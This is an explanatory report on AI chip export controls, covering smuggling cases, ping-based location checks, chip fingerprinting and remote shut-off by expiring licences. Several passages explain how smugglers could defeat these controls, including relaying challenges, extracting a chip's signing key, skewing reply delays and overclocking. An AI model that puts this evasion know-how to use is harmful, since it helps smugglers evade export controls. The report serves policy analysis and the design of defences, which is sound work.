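# Location tracking and remote shut-off in AI chips, and whether importing countries can trust them

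## Why exporters want control over AI chips and importers fear it

Chipmakers can build AI chips with location tracking, which lets someone far away check roughly where a chip is, and remote shut-off, which lets them stop the chip or slow it down. Members of the US Congress want to require location tracking in exported chips because restricted chips keep reaching China, and some researchers have also proposed a shut-off. Importing countries would then own chips that a foreign company or its government could find and perhaps stop.

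### From designer to data centre

An AI chip is a processor made for training and running large AI models in data centres. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and running a model means using it to answer users' requests. The best-known designer is Nvidia, a Californian company whose H100 became the standard AI chip in 2023. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within US legal limits on sales to China.

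Nvidia designs its chips, and a Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, produces the silicon. Server builders such as Dell and Supermicro put the chips into computers, commonly eight to a machine, and sell the computers to data centres and cloud companies. Cloud companies then rent out computing time to their own customers. So the people who use an AI chip may be three or four contracts away from the company that designed it, and in a different country from every other party.

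Two of those parties matter most here. The exporter state is the government whose law governs the chip's sale, usually the United States, wherever the chip is made. The importer is a country, or a company in it, that buys chips designed under another state's law.

### The law follows the chip, but inspectors mostly do not

Export controls forbid companies to send certain goods to certain places without a government licence. For AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes the rules, grants or refuses licences and investigates violations. Since October 2022 companies have needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and BIS has changed which chips this covers several times. The rules also cover re-export, so a firm in Singapore needs US permission to ship a controlled chip on to Shanghai, even if the firm has no presence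 in the United States.

The control never legally lapses, but once a chip has shipped, BIS depends on the buyer's paperwork and on end-use checks, in which officials visit the buyer's premises to see whether the goods are there. A check abroad needs the host government's cooperation and shows only what is in the building that day. BIS is also a small agency, with a total budget of $191 million in mid-2025, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report put the likely profits from three smuggling cases covered in the press at more than double BIS's annual spending on enforcement.

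A Singaporean case shows how quickly governments can lose track of exported AI chips. In February 2025, Singapore's prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam* (2025) records that the case began with an anonymous tip-off and rested on Singapore's own laws, and that no other government had requested it. The servers had gone on to Malaysia. According to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025), Shanmugam, the minister, said he did not know for certain whether they had stayed there, and Singapore had to ask Malaysia and the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* points out that individual chips become much harder to trace once a builder has installed them in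 servers and shipped the whole system.

### How many chips get through

Few people now seriously dispute that AI chips reach China in violation of US rules. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the diversion "indisputable" but says its exact volume remains unknown.

The usual estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 comes from the CNAS report, where it is the middle of a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It is based on a model of two smuggling routes, run many times with different assumptions, rather than on a count. In one route, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and ship them on. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company as a front, buy in bulk from server builders or chip makers, and re-export part of the order.

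The inputs came largely from the press. Six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling, including one order for servers holding 2,400 H100s at $120 million, or about $50,000 a chip. Sellers described relabelling shipments as tea or toys. The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, with a claimed stock that implied around 100,000 H100s, though they called these data patchy and likely unreliable. Traders have good reason to exaggerate their stock and successful smugglers to keep quiet, so the estimate could be too high or too low. If the middle figure is about right, smuggled chips supplied roughly a tenth of the capacity for training AI models that China acquired that year, though the range is again wide, from 1 to 40 percent. CNAS is not neutral, since it argues in the same report for location checks on exported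 chips, but it explains its assumptions clearly enough for a sceptic to change them.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business, is the case that has drawn the most attention since then. According to New York Times reporting retold in Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, it spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors. American officials noticed that the number of chips it imported did not match the data centres it had disclosed. The official account is a joint statement of 16 November 2026 from the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police. The Justice Department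 then took over the investigation, which is now criminal.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, notes that the joint statement announced no charges and gave no number of chips, and that Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List, the US register of firms that need special permission to receive American technology. Prosecutors have charged seventeen people in six other or related smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, over semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to the two departments.

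Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling. Nvidia had long maintained that its most advanced chips were not leaking into China. Huang also said that Nvidia had learned, at some point after 2024, that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres.

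Huang's explanation of how the leak happens was much the same as the one above. He said that Nvidia sells to computer companies, they sell to data centres or clouds, and there are leaks along the path, according to a transcript in the newsletter Decoding Fox News (*An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking*, 2026). Asked about the chips' end users, he answered that "obviously they're not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, Newsweek, 2026).

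Huang conceded that smuggling happens, but he gave no number and did not say that Megaspeed was among the smugglers. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said only that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was doing so. Those claims are about what Nvidia thought and leave open where the chips went. Still, his admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, because Nvidia had a strong commercial interest in denying it.

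He also wrote that no company alone can stop smuggling, and pointed to Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia tool that helps identify chips and locate them after sale. Lawmakers want a compulsory measure. The best-known proposal is the Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025 that would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. BIS could then rely less on a chain of resellers or on a visit that may come a year too late.

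Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, complained in his opening statement that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Even a perfect location check would not detect this remote use, because the chips are where their paperwork lists them.

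### Who holds the signing key

Controls of this kind depend on firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and controls it. Firmware manages power and memory, for instance, and determines which functions are switched on. Most owners never work with it directly. An AI chip normally runs firmware only if the file carries a digital signature made with the maker's private key, a number that the maker keeps secret. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to create signatures.

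In a toy example of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7.

1. The maker reduces the firmware file to a short fingerprint, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters the file. Say the fingerprint is 4.
2. To sign, the maker raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 16. It sends out the file with the signature 16 attached.
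3. The chip works out the fingerprint for itself and gets 4. It then cubes the signature, divides by 33, and again gets a remainder of 4. The numbers match, so the chip runs the file.

Suppose the chip's owner, a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, edits the file to remove a routine that reports the chip's location. The file's fingerprint changes to 5, but the old signature still yields 4. Because the two don't match, the chip rejects the file. A valid signature for the edited file would be 14, which the maker could compute from its private key. The owner could also find 14 by trial and error because the numbers in this example are small, but guessing is hopeless with real RSA keys, which are hundreds of digits long.

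The checking has to start from a hardware root of trust, which nobody can edit. This is a small piece of circuitry and code, fixed at the factory, that holds the public key (or a fingerprint of it) and checks the first piece of firmware to load. That piece checks the next one, and so on. Short of a physical attack on the chip, the owner cannot bypass the check by installing its own key.

Whoever holds the signing key decides what software the chip will accept, no matter who bought the chip or who guards the building it is in. This arrangement keeps criminals and spies from planting their own firmware, a protection that cloud companies badly need because they rent machines to strangers. But a valid signature shows only who approved a file, not what the file does, so an update that added an off switch would pass the check as easily as one that fixed a fault.

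The owner keeps some control, because someone usually has to install an update and a wary owner can decline. Declining becomes harder to sustain as the owner misses more security fixes and new software requires newer firmware, and it doesn't protect against a function that was in the chip from the start.

In attestation, the chip itself produces a signature to prove its identity and firmware to an outsider. Each chip leaves the factory with its own private key, and the maker vouches for the matching public key. A server sends the chip a random number, so that nobody can record an old answer and replay it. The chip signs that number together with a fingerprint of the firmware it is running, and sends the result back. Owners can use this to check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware. An exporting state could use the same signed message to confirm that a particular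 chip is switched on somewhere and running approved software, but the message does not show what that software can do.

### What the importer has to fear

Importers have two separate worries. The first is that the exporting state will refuse the next shipment. There is plenty of precedent for this. Nvidia could sell the H20 to China until Washington restricted it in April 2025. Other countries are at risk too. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that by May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded a Biden administration rule that would have regulated the flow of advanced AI chips around the world, and had not yet named a replacement. A government planning a data centre that takes years to build has to guess which rule will apply when it places its second order. A refusal leaves its installed chips working, so it hurts gradually, as those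 chips age and competitors buy better ones.

The other worry is that someone abroad will monitor the installed chips or shut them off. A shutdown would disrupt hospitals, banks and ministries that relied on the chips the same day it happened. In July 2025 China accused Nvidia of selling it H20 chips with such features built in, which Nvidia denied. America's friends have milder concerns. Huang told the senators that not every customer or country would necessarily accept Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool. Nvidia nonetheless announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use it, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* for the trade publication CRN.

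BIS struggles to enforce its export rules because it loses practical control of a chip once the chip ships. That same loss of control is a large part of what makes the purchase safe for an honest importer. Any feature that extends the exporter's control after shipment takes away some of that safety, even for buyers who never meant to smuggle anything.

Exporters try to calm both worries with what can be called an access promise, an assurance that the importer will be able to buy chips and keep using those it has bought. This may be a treaty, a licence, a contract or a president's word. In May 2025 Donald Trump toured the Middle East and announced several deals to send AI chips there, the same week that the House version of the Chip Security Act appeared. Announcements like Trump's are mostly about buying. Exporters have seldom had to spell out the promise of continued use, because they had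 few ways to interfere with chips they had already sold.

Built-in controls would give them one. Would that make a promise of access harder for an importer to believe? If so, could a maker restore the importer's confidence with limits on the chip's design that the importer can check without trusting the maker?

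## How a chip's location can be checked from afar

Location verification is any method of checking where an exported chip is. For example, an official can check serial numbers in person, or a server in another city can time how quickly the chip responds to a message. The methods differ widely in cost, in how easily an owner can cheat them, and in how much they intrude on honest owners.

### Inspectors, paperwork and satellites

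Site inspection is the oldest method. It works well if the inspector checks that the machines run, but an inspector who only looks at them is easy to fool. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors accuse three men connected to the server builder Supermicro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The real servers had allegedly already left for China, so the inspectors found dummy machines with the maker's labels and serial-number stickers on them. One of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm.

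Inspections also take a lot of labour. It takes less work to have the owner or an auditor sign an inventory certificate, which lists the chips on the premises. BIS already requires inventory logs and half-yearly reports from foreign data centres that it has approved in advance. But a certificate is reliable only if the signer is honest. Video inspection is a little better, though AI can now fake a live feed, so the auditor has to give unscripted instructions, such as asking the staff to hold up a code.

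Avellar and Grunewald also suggest picking chips at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to the nearest US embassy or consulate. No one has tried this for export controls. They argue that it would burden owners very little, since data centres swap out faulty chips anyway. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 percent of its 1,056 GPUs a year. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of processor to which Nvidia's AI chips belong.)

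Satellite positioning, which phones use, is poorly suited to AI chips. A GPS receiver works out its position from the arrival times of faint radio signals, and in good conditions it is accurate to within a few metres. These signals seldom reach AI chips, which sit in metal racks inside large buildings full of electrical interference. The chips would also need extra hardware to receive the signals.

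Even a rooftop GPS antenna would not help much, because the chip's owner would control the cable. Civilian GPS signals are also easy to imitate. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites researchers who built a GPS spoofer for about $200. Another team steered an $80 million yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong. A chip's internet address is no safer to rely on, since the owner can route its traffic through another country.

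### Timing a signed reply

Ping-based location verification relies on the travel time of a message, which an owner can lengthen but cannot shorten below a physical minimum. A ping is a short message that one computer sends to another in order to time the answer. IAPS adapted the idea from earlier research on whether cloud companies really store their customers' data in the country they promised. A later, unsigned outline with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, gives more of the practical detail. For a chip that ought to be in Singapore, the check would go roughly like this:

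1. The operator of the system sets up a landmark server, a computer at a known place, in or near Singapore. The chip's owner adjusts its firewall so that the two can communicate.
2. The chip proves its identity by attestation, the signed message described earlier.
3. The landmark server sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number, and starts its clock.
4. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it. Most AI chips cannot use the internet directly, so an ordinary processor in the same machine passes the messages along. That processor must never get hold of the key.
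5. The landmark server stops its clock when the reply arrives, and checks the signature.
6. It repeats the exchange about 20 times and keeps the fastest time, because congestion on the network only ever slows a reply.
7. It converts that time into a maximum distance. Other landmark servers do the same, and the chip must be somewhere inside all of their circles.

A single odd result may only mean a network fault, so the outline recommends comparing measurements over hours or days before flagging a chip as suspicious.

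### From milliseconds to kilometres

The conversion in the last step takes one line:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Suppose a landmark server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives the reply 5 milliseconds later. The signal has travelled both ways in that time, so the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.005 ÷ 2 = 500 km away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply through fibre from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

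Each millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to the possible distance, so the method gives only a rough location. The 500 km circle includes Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. Even a reply within one millisecond would not show whether a chip was in Singapore or in the Malaysian state of Johor, just across a narrow strait. A ping could have shown Singapore's investigators that the servers in their fraud case had not gone on to China, but it might not have shown whether the servers were in Singapore or Johor.

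A smuggler might use a link faster than fibre, such as radio or a satellite laser. The operator can allow for that by using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, in the formula. The 5-millisecond reply then gives a limit of 750 km, which still excludes Shenzhen and holds for any link, since no signal can travel faster.

The looser bound makes it harder to clear honest owners. In IAPS's worked example, a chip in Tokyo answers a landmark in Osaka with a one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds, half the round trip. At fibre speed the chip is within 933 km, so it is very unlikely to be in China. At vacuum speed the limit becomes 1,400 km, just far enough to include Shanghai, so the check can no longer rule out China. After trying real network timings, IAPS estimated that failures of this kind might affect more than half of all checks.

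A quick reply can show that a chip is near the landmark, but a slow one cannot show that it is far away, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. IAPS found that a message's round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is.

The method is hard to cheat because added delay can make a chip look farther from the landmark but never nearer. An owner who controls the server and the cable can widen the circle by holding back a reply, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than light could carry it, and cannot prepare it in advance because the challenge is random. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that heavy delay could leave a circle covering most of the globe, which is suspicious in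 itself. IAPS proposes a fixed time limit, and the system would treat any chip that misses it as possibly being in a restricted country.

That guarantee covers only the outer limit. Some systems also estimate the chip's position from how long messages usually take to travel a given distance, and an owner can skew this estimate by delaying some replies more than others. IAPS cites experiments in which attackers shifted a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74 percent chance of going undetected. A private fibre line with no queues can also make a chip seem nearer than it is, because its replies arrive faster than usual, although the signal still stays within the fibre limit. Regulators would do better to ignore the estimate and rely on the outer limit.

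### What trials and cost estimates show

Avellar and Grunewald describe a "rudimentary" but successful demonstration of the method on Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, which suggests that operators could rent landmarks instead of building them. Neither account gives the number of chips or the accuracy, so the demonstration shows little more than that an H100 can take part in such an exchange. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that Nvidia later built optional software on the same principle.

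Alpay and Alpay (2026) give better figures on accuracy in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented GPUs and tried to confirm the machines' locations. For a B200, one of Nvidia's newer AI chips, they used 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a public network for measuring the internet. They discarded one probe's reading because it was physically impossible. The rest put the machine within 44 km of the data centre where the provider said it was, and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. The closest probe received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which by the formula means the machine was no more than 79 km from that probe.

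With a V100, an older chip, they used almost as many probes, but the nearest useful one showed only that the chip was within 298 km of it, and the result was correct only to within 270 km. In a third test, on a machine advertised as being in Sofia, they used 30 landmarks that were more widely scattered. The tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the timings could not rule out Reykjavik. A single nearby landmark narrows down a chip's location more than many distant ones do.

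These tests checked only the arithmetic. Alpay and Alpay timed the network connection of the machine that held the GPU, the GPU did not sign the replies, and no one was trying to deceive the researchers.

Cost estimates have risen with further study. In 2024 IAPS estimated that several dozen landmarks would cover the world, and that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It allowed $2,000 to $6,500 a year for running each server and described the sums as extremely tentative. A later IAPS estimate, which Transformer reported, was 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Avellar and Grunewald now use that range and add up to $1 million for the firmware.

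Even the top of that range is about a tenth of the reported price of the smuggled H100 order mentioned earlier. But it covers only the servers, not the cost of sending someone to find out why a chip has stopped responding.

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published a more guarded assessment in September 2026. They compared ways to verify a chip's location on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Pings and physical inspections did best, ahead of inventory tools, video, mailing chips in for examination, and other ways of locating chips remotely. They judged that a ping system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". A companion analysis, summarised on CSET's *export controls* page, found pings more cost-effective than inspections and recommended combining pings with a small number of inspections.

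The CSET team expects the system to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs. It also warns that location checks have "significant shortcomings", which it thinks have had too little attention. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective, but CSET's caution seems better founded, since nobody has yet published a trial of a full system against people with money at stake.

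A chip can answer pings only once it is running and online, so the system can't locate chips in ships and warehouses. If smugglers divert a chip on the way, it never reports from anywhere, and only someone who knows that it should have reported by now will notice. This is a good reason for one of CSET's main recommendations, that a single body should be responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, however many times it changes hands. CSET would have a certified third party run the servers.

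The team would also let companies choose their method during a test period, after which BIS could impose one or leave the choice open. Some flexibility is probably unavoidable. Trade associations have objected that many data centres keep their machines off the internet, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund. Those sites would need inspections or certificates instead.

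### Answering in another chip's name

Everything so far assumes that the reply comes from the right chip. A smuggler might leave a small computer in Singapore to receive the challenge, forward it to the real chip in Shenzhen and relay the signed answer back. This would not make the chip appear to be in Singapore, because the message would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back, which takes at least 26 milliseconds. To avoid that delay, the computer in Singapore would have to sign the answer itself, which requires the chip's private key.

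The key is inside the silicon, and James Petrie, a chip-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that it is very small and difficult to remove. But Tee and Happel (2026) note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design this part of its chips to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access, and that an attacker with specialised laboratory equipment might be able to read the key out. A decoy in Singapore could then use the key to answer every challenge on time while the real chip worked somewhere else. Each chip has its own key, so the attacker would have to repeat this for every chip moved, but a government might think that worth the trouble.

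Tee and Happel, who presented their work at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, propose to recognise a chip by the tiny physical differences that manufacturing leaves between GPUs of the same model. Their test program makes the many processing units on a GPU compete to add one to a shared counter, over many rounds, and records the order in which they do so. This order varies from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint.

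A starting number, the seed, determines which parts of each unit take part and how long they wait before joining the race. Different seeds give different fingerprints, so an owner cannot store one result and send it every time. Before selling a chip, the maker would run the program with many seeds and keep the results. Later, a server would send one of those seeds to the chip, compare the new fingerprint with the stored one, and time the reply as in an ordinary ping.

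The program was tested on 24 rented H200 chips, with two seeds per chip and ten runs per seed, for a total of 480 runs. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the stored record, and the other two were used to test whether the program could identify the chip. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, compared with about 4 percent for guessing. Taking the better match of two runs raised the figure to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval whose lower bound was 98.5 percent.

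The fingerprints are real, but telling 24 chips apart is much easier than telling apart the hundreds of thousands a regulator would have to track. Tee and Happel say they still need to check whether a fingerprint survives transport, temperature changes and the chip's working life. Alpay and Alpay report a slightly encouraging result for a different kind of fingerprint, which barely changed during six hours of heavy load on one GPU.

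Timing is a harder problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, over a hundred times longer than a message needs to get from Singapore to Shenzhen and back. An owner who made the program run one percent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide the whole round trip. Tee and Happel recognise this danger and mention overclocking (running a chip above its rated speed) as one way to gain that time. A fingerprint cannot replace the key until the test is much shorter or its running time far more predictable.

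### What the importer gives up

The landmark's operator learns from each successful ping which chip answered, when, how quickly and from what internet address. If the exchange includes full attestation, the operator also learns what firmware the chip is running. The operator learns nothing about the data on the chip or any model being trained on it. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that a ping would reveal "nothing about what the customer's doing with the chip".

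A record of every chip in a country reveals more than the location of a single chip, because anyone who holds it can count the chips and see where they are concentrated. IAPS lists detecting large clusters as one possible use of location data, and suggests that regulators could use the data to roughly estimate the size of the models being trained. A defence ministry would probably mind others having this information, though a company may not, particularly if it already advertises its data centres.

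The precision depends on the landmark servers. The CAIS Action Fund puts it at about 50 miles (80 km), the unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts it at around 100 km, and IAPS gives a range from 10 to 1,000 km. The method doesn't guarantee this coarseness, though supporters present it as a protection for the owner. An operator can locate chips more precisely by putting more servers around a city, and IAPS thinks that enough of them might make it possible to check which data centre a chip is in. An importer who cares about this should ask for a written limit on precision.

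Nobody has settled how often the checks would happen. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, BIS periodically asks exporters or owners to start a round of pings, so the owner knows about each one. An automatic system could check far more often, but an hourly log would also show when the machines were switched off. A check every few months would reveal much less and would probably be enough to show that a chip had not left the country for good.

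Proposals also differ on who would receive the results. Avellar and Grunewald would have chip makers run the landmarks and record the answers, while CSET prefers a third party. The CAIS Action Fund says that under the bill the data would stay with companies, which would notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That would limit routine surveillance, but Washington might still see the rest of an importer's data. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records when investigating Megaspeed, and it could ask for location records too.

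A location check does not let the operator stop the chip. The landmark sends a random number and the chip sends back a signature, which does not affect how the chip runs. The chip keeps working even if its owner refuses to answer or it turns up in the wrong country. The exporting state can then send an inspector, prosecute someone or refuse the next order, but it could already do these things before location checks.

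Geofencing, which makes a chip work only inside permitted territory, requires more than a way to locate the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes between a regulator learning where a chip is and the chip determining its own location and restricting itself. In the second case, the firmware must contain a routine that slows or stops the chip.

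The chip must also verify the servers it is measuring against. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus said that an owner with a private data centre can set up fake servers next door and use them to give the chip a false location, unless the real servers prove their identity. Burga told the same publication that location verification "doesn't really add a new attack surface", whereas remote shut-off could create new security vulnerabilities.

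He is right about the ping itself, but it would reach the chip in a signed firmware update, and a later update could add a routine that acts on the result. Advocates of location checks have already suggested this. IAPS discusses disabling or slowing chips if regulators cannot verify their location, and the unsigned outline proposes slowing or deactivating chips that fail checks, once the system has proved accurate and secure.

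## How a chip could be shut off from afar

Remote disablement means stopping or slowing a chip from afar, either by sending it a command or by withholding a permission it needs. A command has to reach the chip, so it works best when the owner is honest and keeps the machines online. Withholding a permission also works on chips that a smuggler has disconnected from the network.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill from July 2026, covers AI models rather than chips. It would make leading AI companies build a shutdown switch for their models and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*).

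### Commands, permissions and neglect

A kill switch stops the chip when the holder of the right key sends a command. If the chip can't be reached at that moment, it keeps running. The owner would probably learn of the command only when the machines stopped. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, decides against this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded chips in unknown places with no internet connection. Those conditions are much more likely to apply to a smuggler's chips than to a bank's.

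A chip with an expiring licence runs only while the licence is current, so the exporter can shut it off by not issuing a new one. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver must keep holding for the train to move. The chip can stay offline, because someone can bring it the licence as a file. If its connection is cut and nobody brings a file, the chip keeps working until its current licence expires. The owner gets some warning when the next licence fails to arrive.

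Geofencing makes a chip's permission to run depend on where it is. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes firmware that would make a chip deactivate or limit itself in an unauthorised area, with no change to the hardware. Nobody has to give an order when the chip crosses a border, but someone has to choose the permitted countries, and a new list could shut off chips that had never moved. A chip that measures its position against landmark servers must go online from time to time, so designers have to decide what it does when it cannot connect. If it keeps working, a smuggler can avoid the check by keeping it offline. If it stops, a damaged undersea cable could idle a law-abiding data centre. The owner could see the regular traffic to the servers, but might not see a change to the list.

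Throttling slows a chip instead of stopping it. A command, a lapsed licence or a failed location check could each trigger it, so whether it needs a connection depends on the trigger. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, suggested that an unlicensed chip should fall back to 1 percent of its performance. A month's calculation would then take more than eight years. Any owner would notice a slowdown that large, but might blame the loss of a tenth of a chip's speed on overheating or a bad software release.

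Nvidia already limits performance for some customers who lack a licence. Its virtual GPU software lets several virtual machines, which are simulated computers, share one physical chip. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, each machine fetches a licence over the network when it starts. Without one, it runs normally at first, then slows after 20 minutes and again after 24 hours. Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference* lists the penalties, which include a limit of three frames per second and the loss of CUDA, the Nvidia system on which most AI programs rely. The penalties end when the machine obtains a licence. According to Nvidia's manual for the licence server, the server can sit on the customer's own network and hold licences downloaded from Nvidia's website. This system collects fees for optional software and does not let Nvidia shut off the whole chip.

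A maker can also stop supplying repairs, firmware or drivers, the software that lets programs use the chip. This requires no special feature in the chip and no connection to it, and the owner will notice when the updates stop. The chips keep working, but their security faults go unfixed and they cannot run a growing number of new programs.

### A licence measured in clock cycles

Researchers have worked out the expiring licence, called offline licensing, in the most detail. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a hardened security module for every high-performance data centre AI chip. The module would block the chip if its firmware was out of date or if it lacked a required licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make this secure enough, mainly because the module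 has to withstand tampering by the chip's owner.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a simpler version that could reach chips already sold, through a firmware update. The licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs it with a private key, and the firmware contains the matching public key. The chip then does the following:

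1. It starts up, checks its firmware as usual and looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible number and that the signature is valid.
3. If no licence passes, it reports an error and does no computing until the owner supplies one.
4. If a licence passes, the chip records the serial number, so that nobody can use the same file twice, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
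5. It counts the allowance down as it works. At zero it halts and goes back to looking for a licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. A chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use them up in just under six days.

The owner can request licences by email or through a website, even for chips with no internet connection. The regulator decides whether to grant them, and the chip maker could pass on the approved files. Petrie thinks companies would prefer this to giving a regulator remote access to their machines.

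Licensing would still be a nuisance. A chip that loses power also loses whatever remained of its current licence. The chip also has to record used licences in memory its owner cannot erase, and Petrie guesses that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of it. If each licence used up one bit and a chip had 100, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover five years.

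Owners might also stockpile licences, which would let them keep computing after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. Petrie treats this as an attack and would require the chip to prove by attestation that it has spent its old licences before it gets more. An honest importer would see the same stockpile as insurance. The number of unused licences an owner may hold is one of the most important terms in any such scheme, because it sets how long the chips would run after the regulator refused to issue more.

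Petrie's 2025 design is much harder to defeat, but it requires new chips. It spreads thousands of small circuits across the chip, each controlling an essential operation such as addition or data routing. Each circuit generates a random number, waits for a licence signed for that number, and stops its part of the chip when the licensed allowance runs out. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the logic around them. At up to 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 circuits would take up about half a percent of an H100. Licensing would be a greater burden. Petrie's calculation assumes 1,000 circuits per chip and two licences a day for each circuit, so a data centre with 10,000 chips would need 20 million licences a day.

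By 2026, remote shut-off had been explored more in papers than in hardware. In an early demonstration in November 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model, according to a Wired article excerpted by CNAS (2024). The demonstration used an ordinary processor to protect a model and did not show an AI chip shutting itself off. In April 2026, Ansari classed both off-switches and remote disablement as "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without working prototypes. Three months later, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) described circuits that would restrict a chip's access to fast memory and slow some AI tasks by up to 80 percent. Ma and Forzani tested the circuits only in a simulation of an older Nvidia chip, the A100.

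Petrie estimates that firmware licensing would take three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version. This seems to conflict with Ansari's rating, largely because the two have different opponents in mind. Stopping a government laboratory from prising chips open is a research problem, but it is far easier to stop a data centre operator who installs updates and never tampers with the chips, as is the case for most importers.

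### How quickly 10,000 chips would stop

The table applies each route to a data centre with 10,000 chips. In the second column, the failure rate comes from the American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier. The other figures in that column are assumptions chosen to show the differences in scale.

| Route | Assumptions | First chips stop | Last chips stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch already in place | All chips are online | Within minutes | Within minutes |
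| Licences refused, no stockpile | Each lasts six days; expiry dates are spread evenly | Same day, about 1,700 chips | Day 6 |
| Licences refused, three spares per chip | As above | Day 18 | Day 24 |
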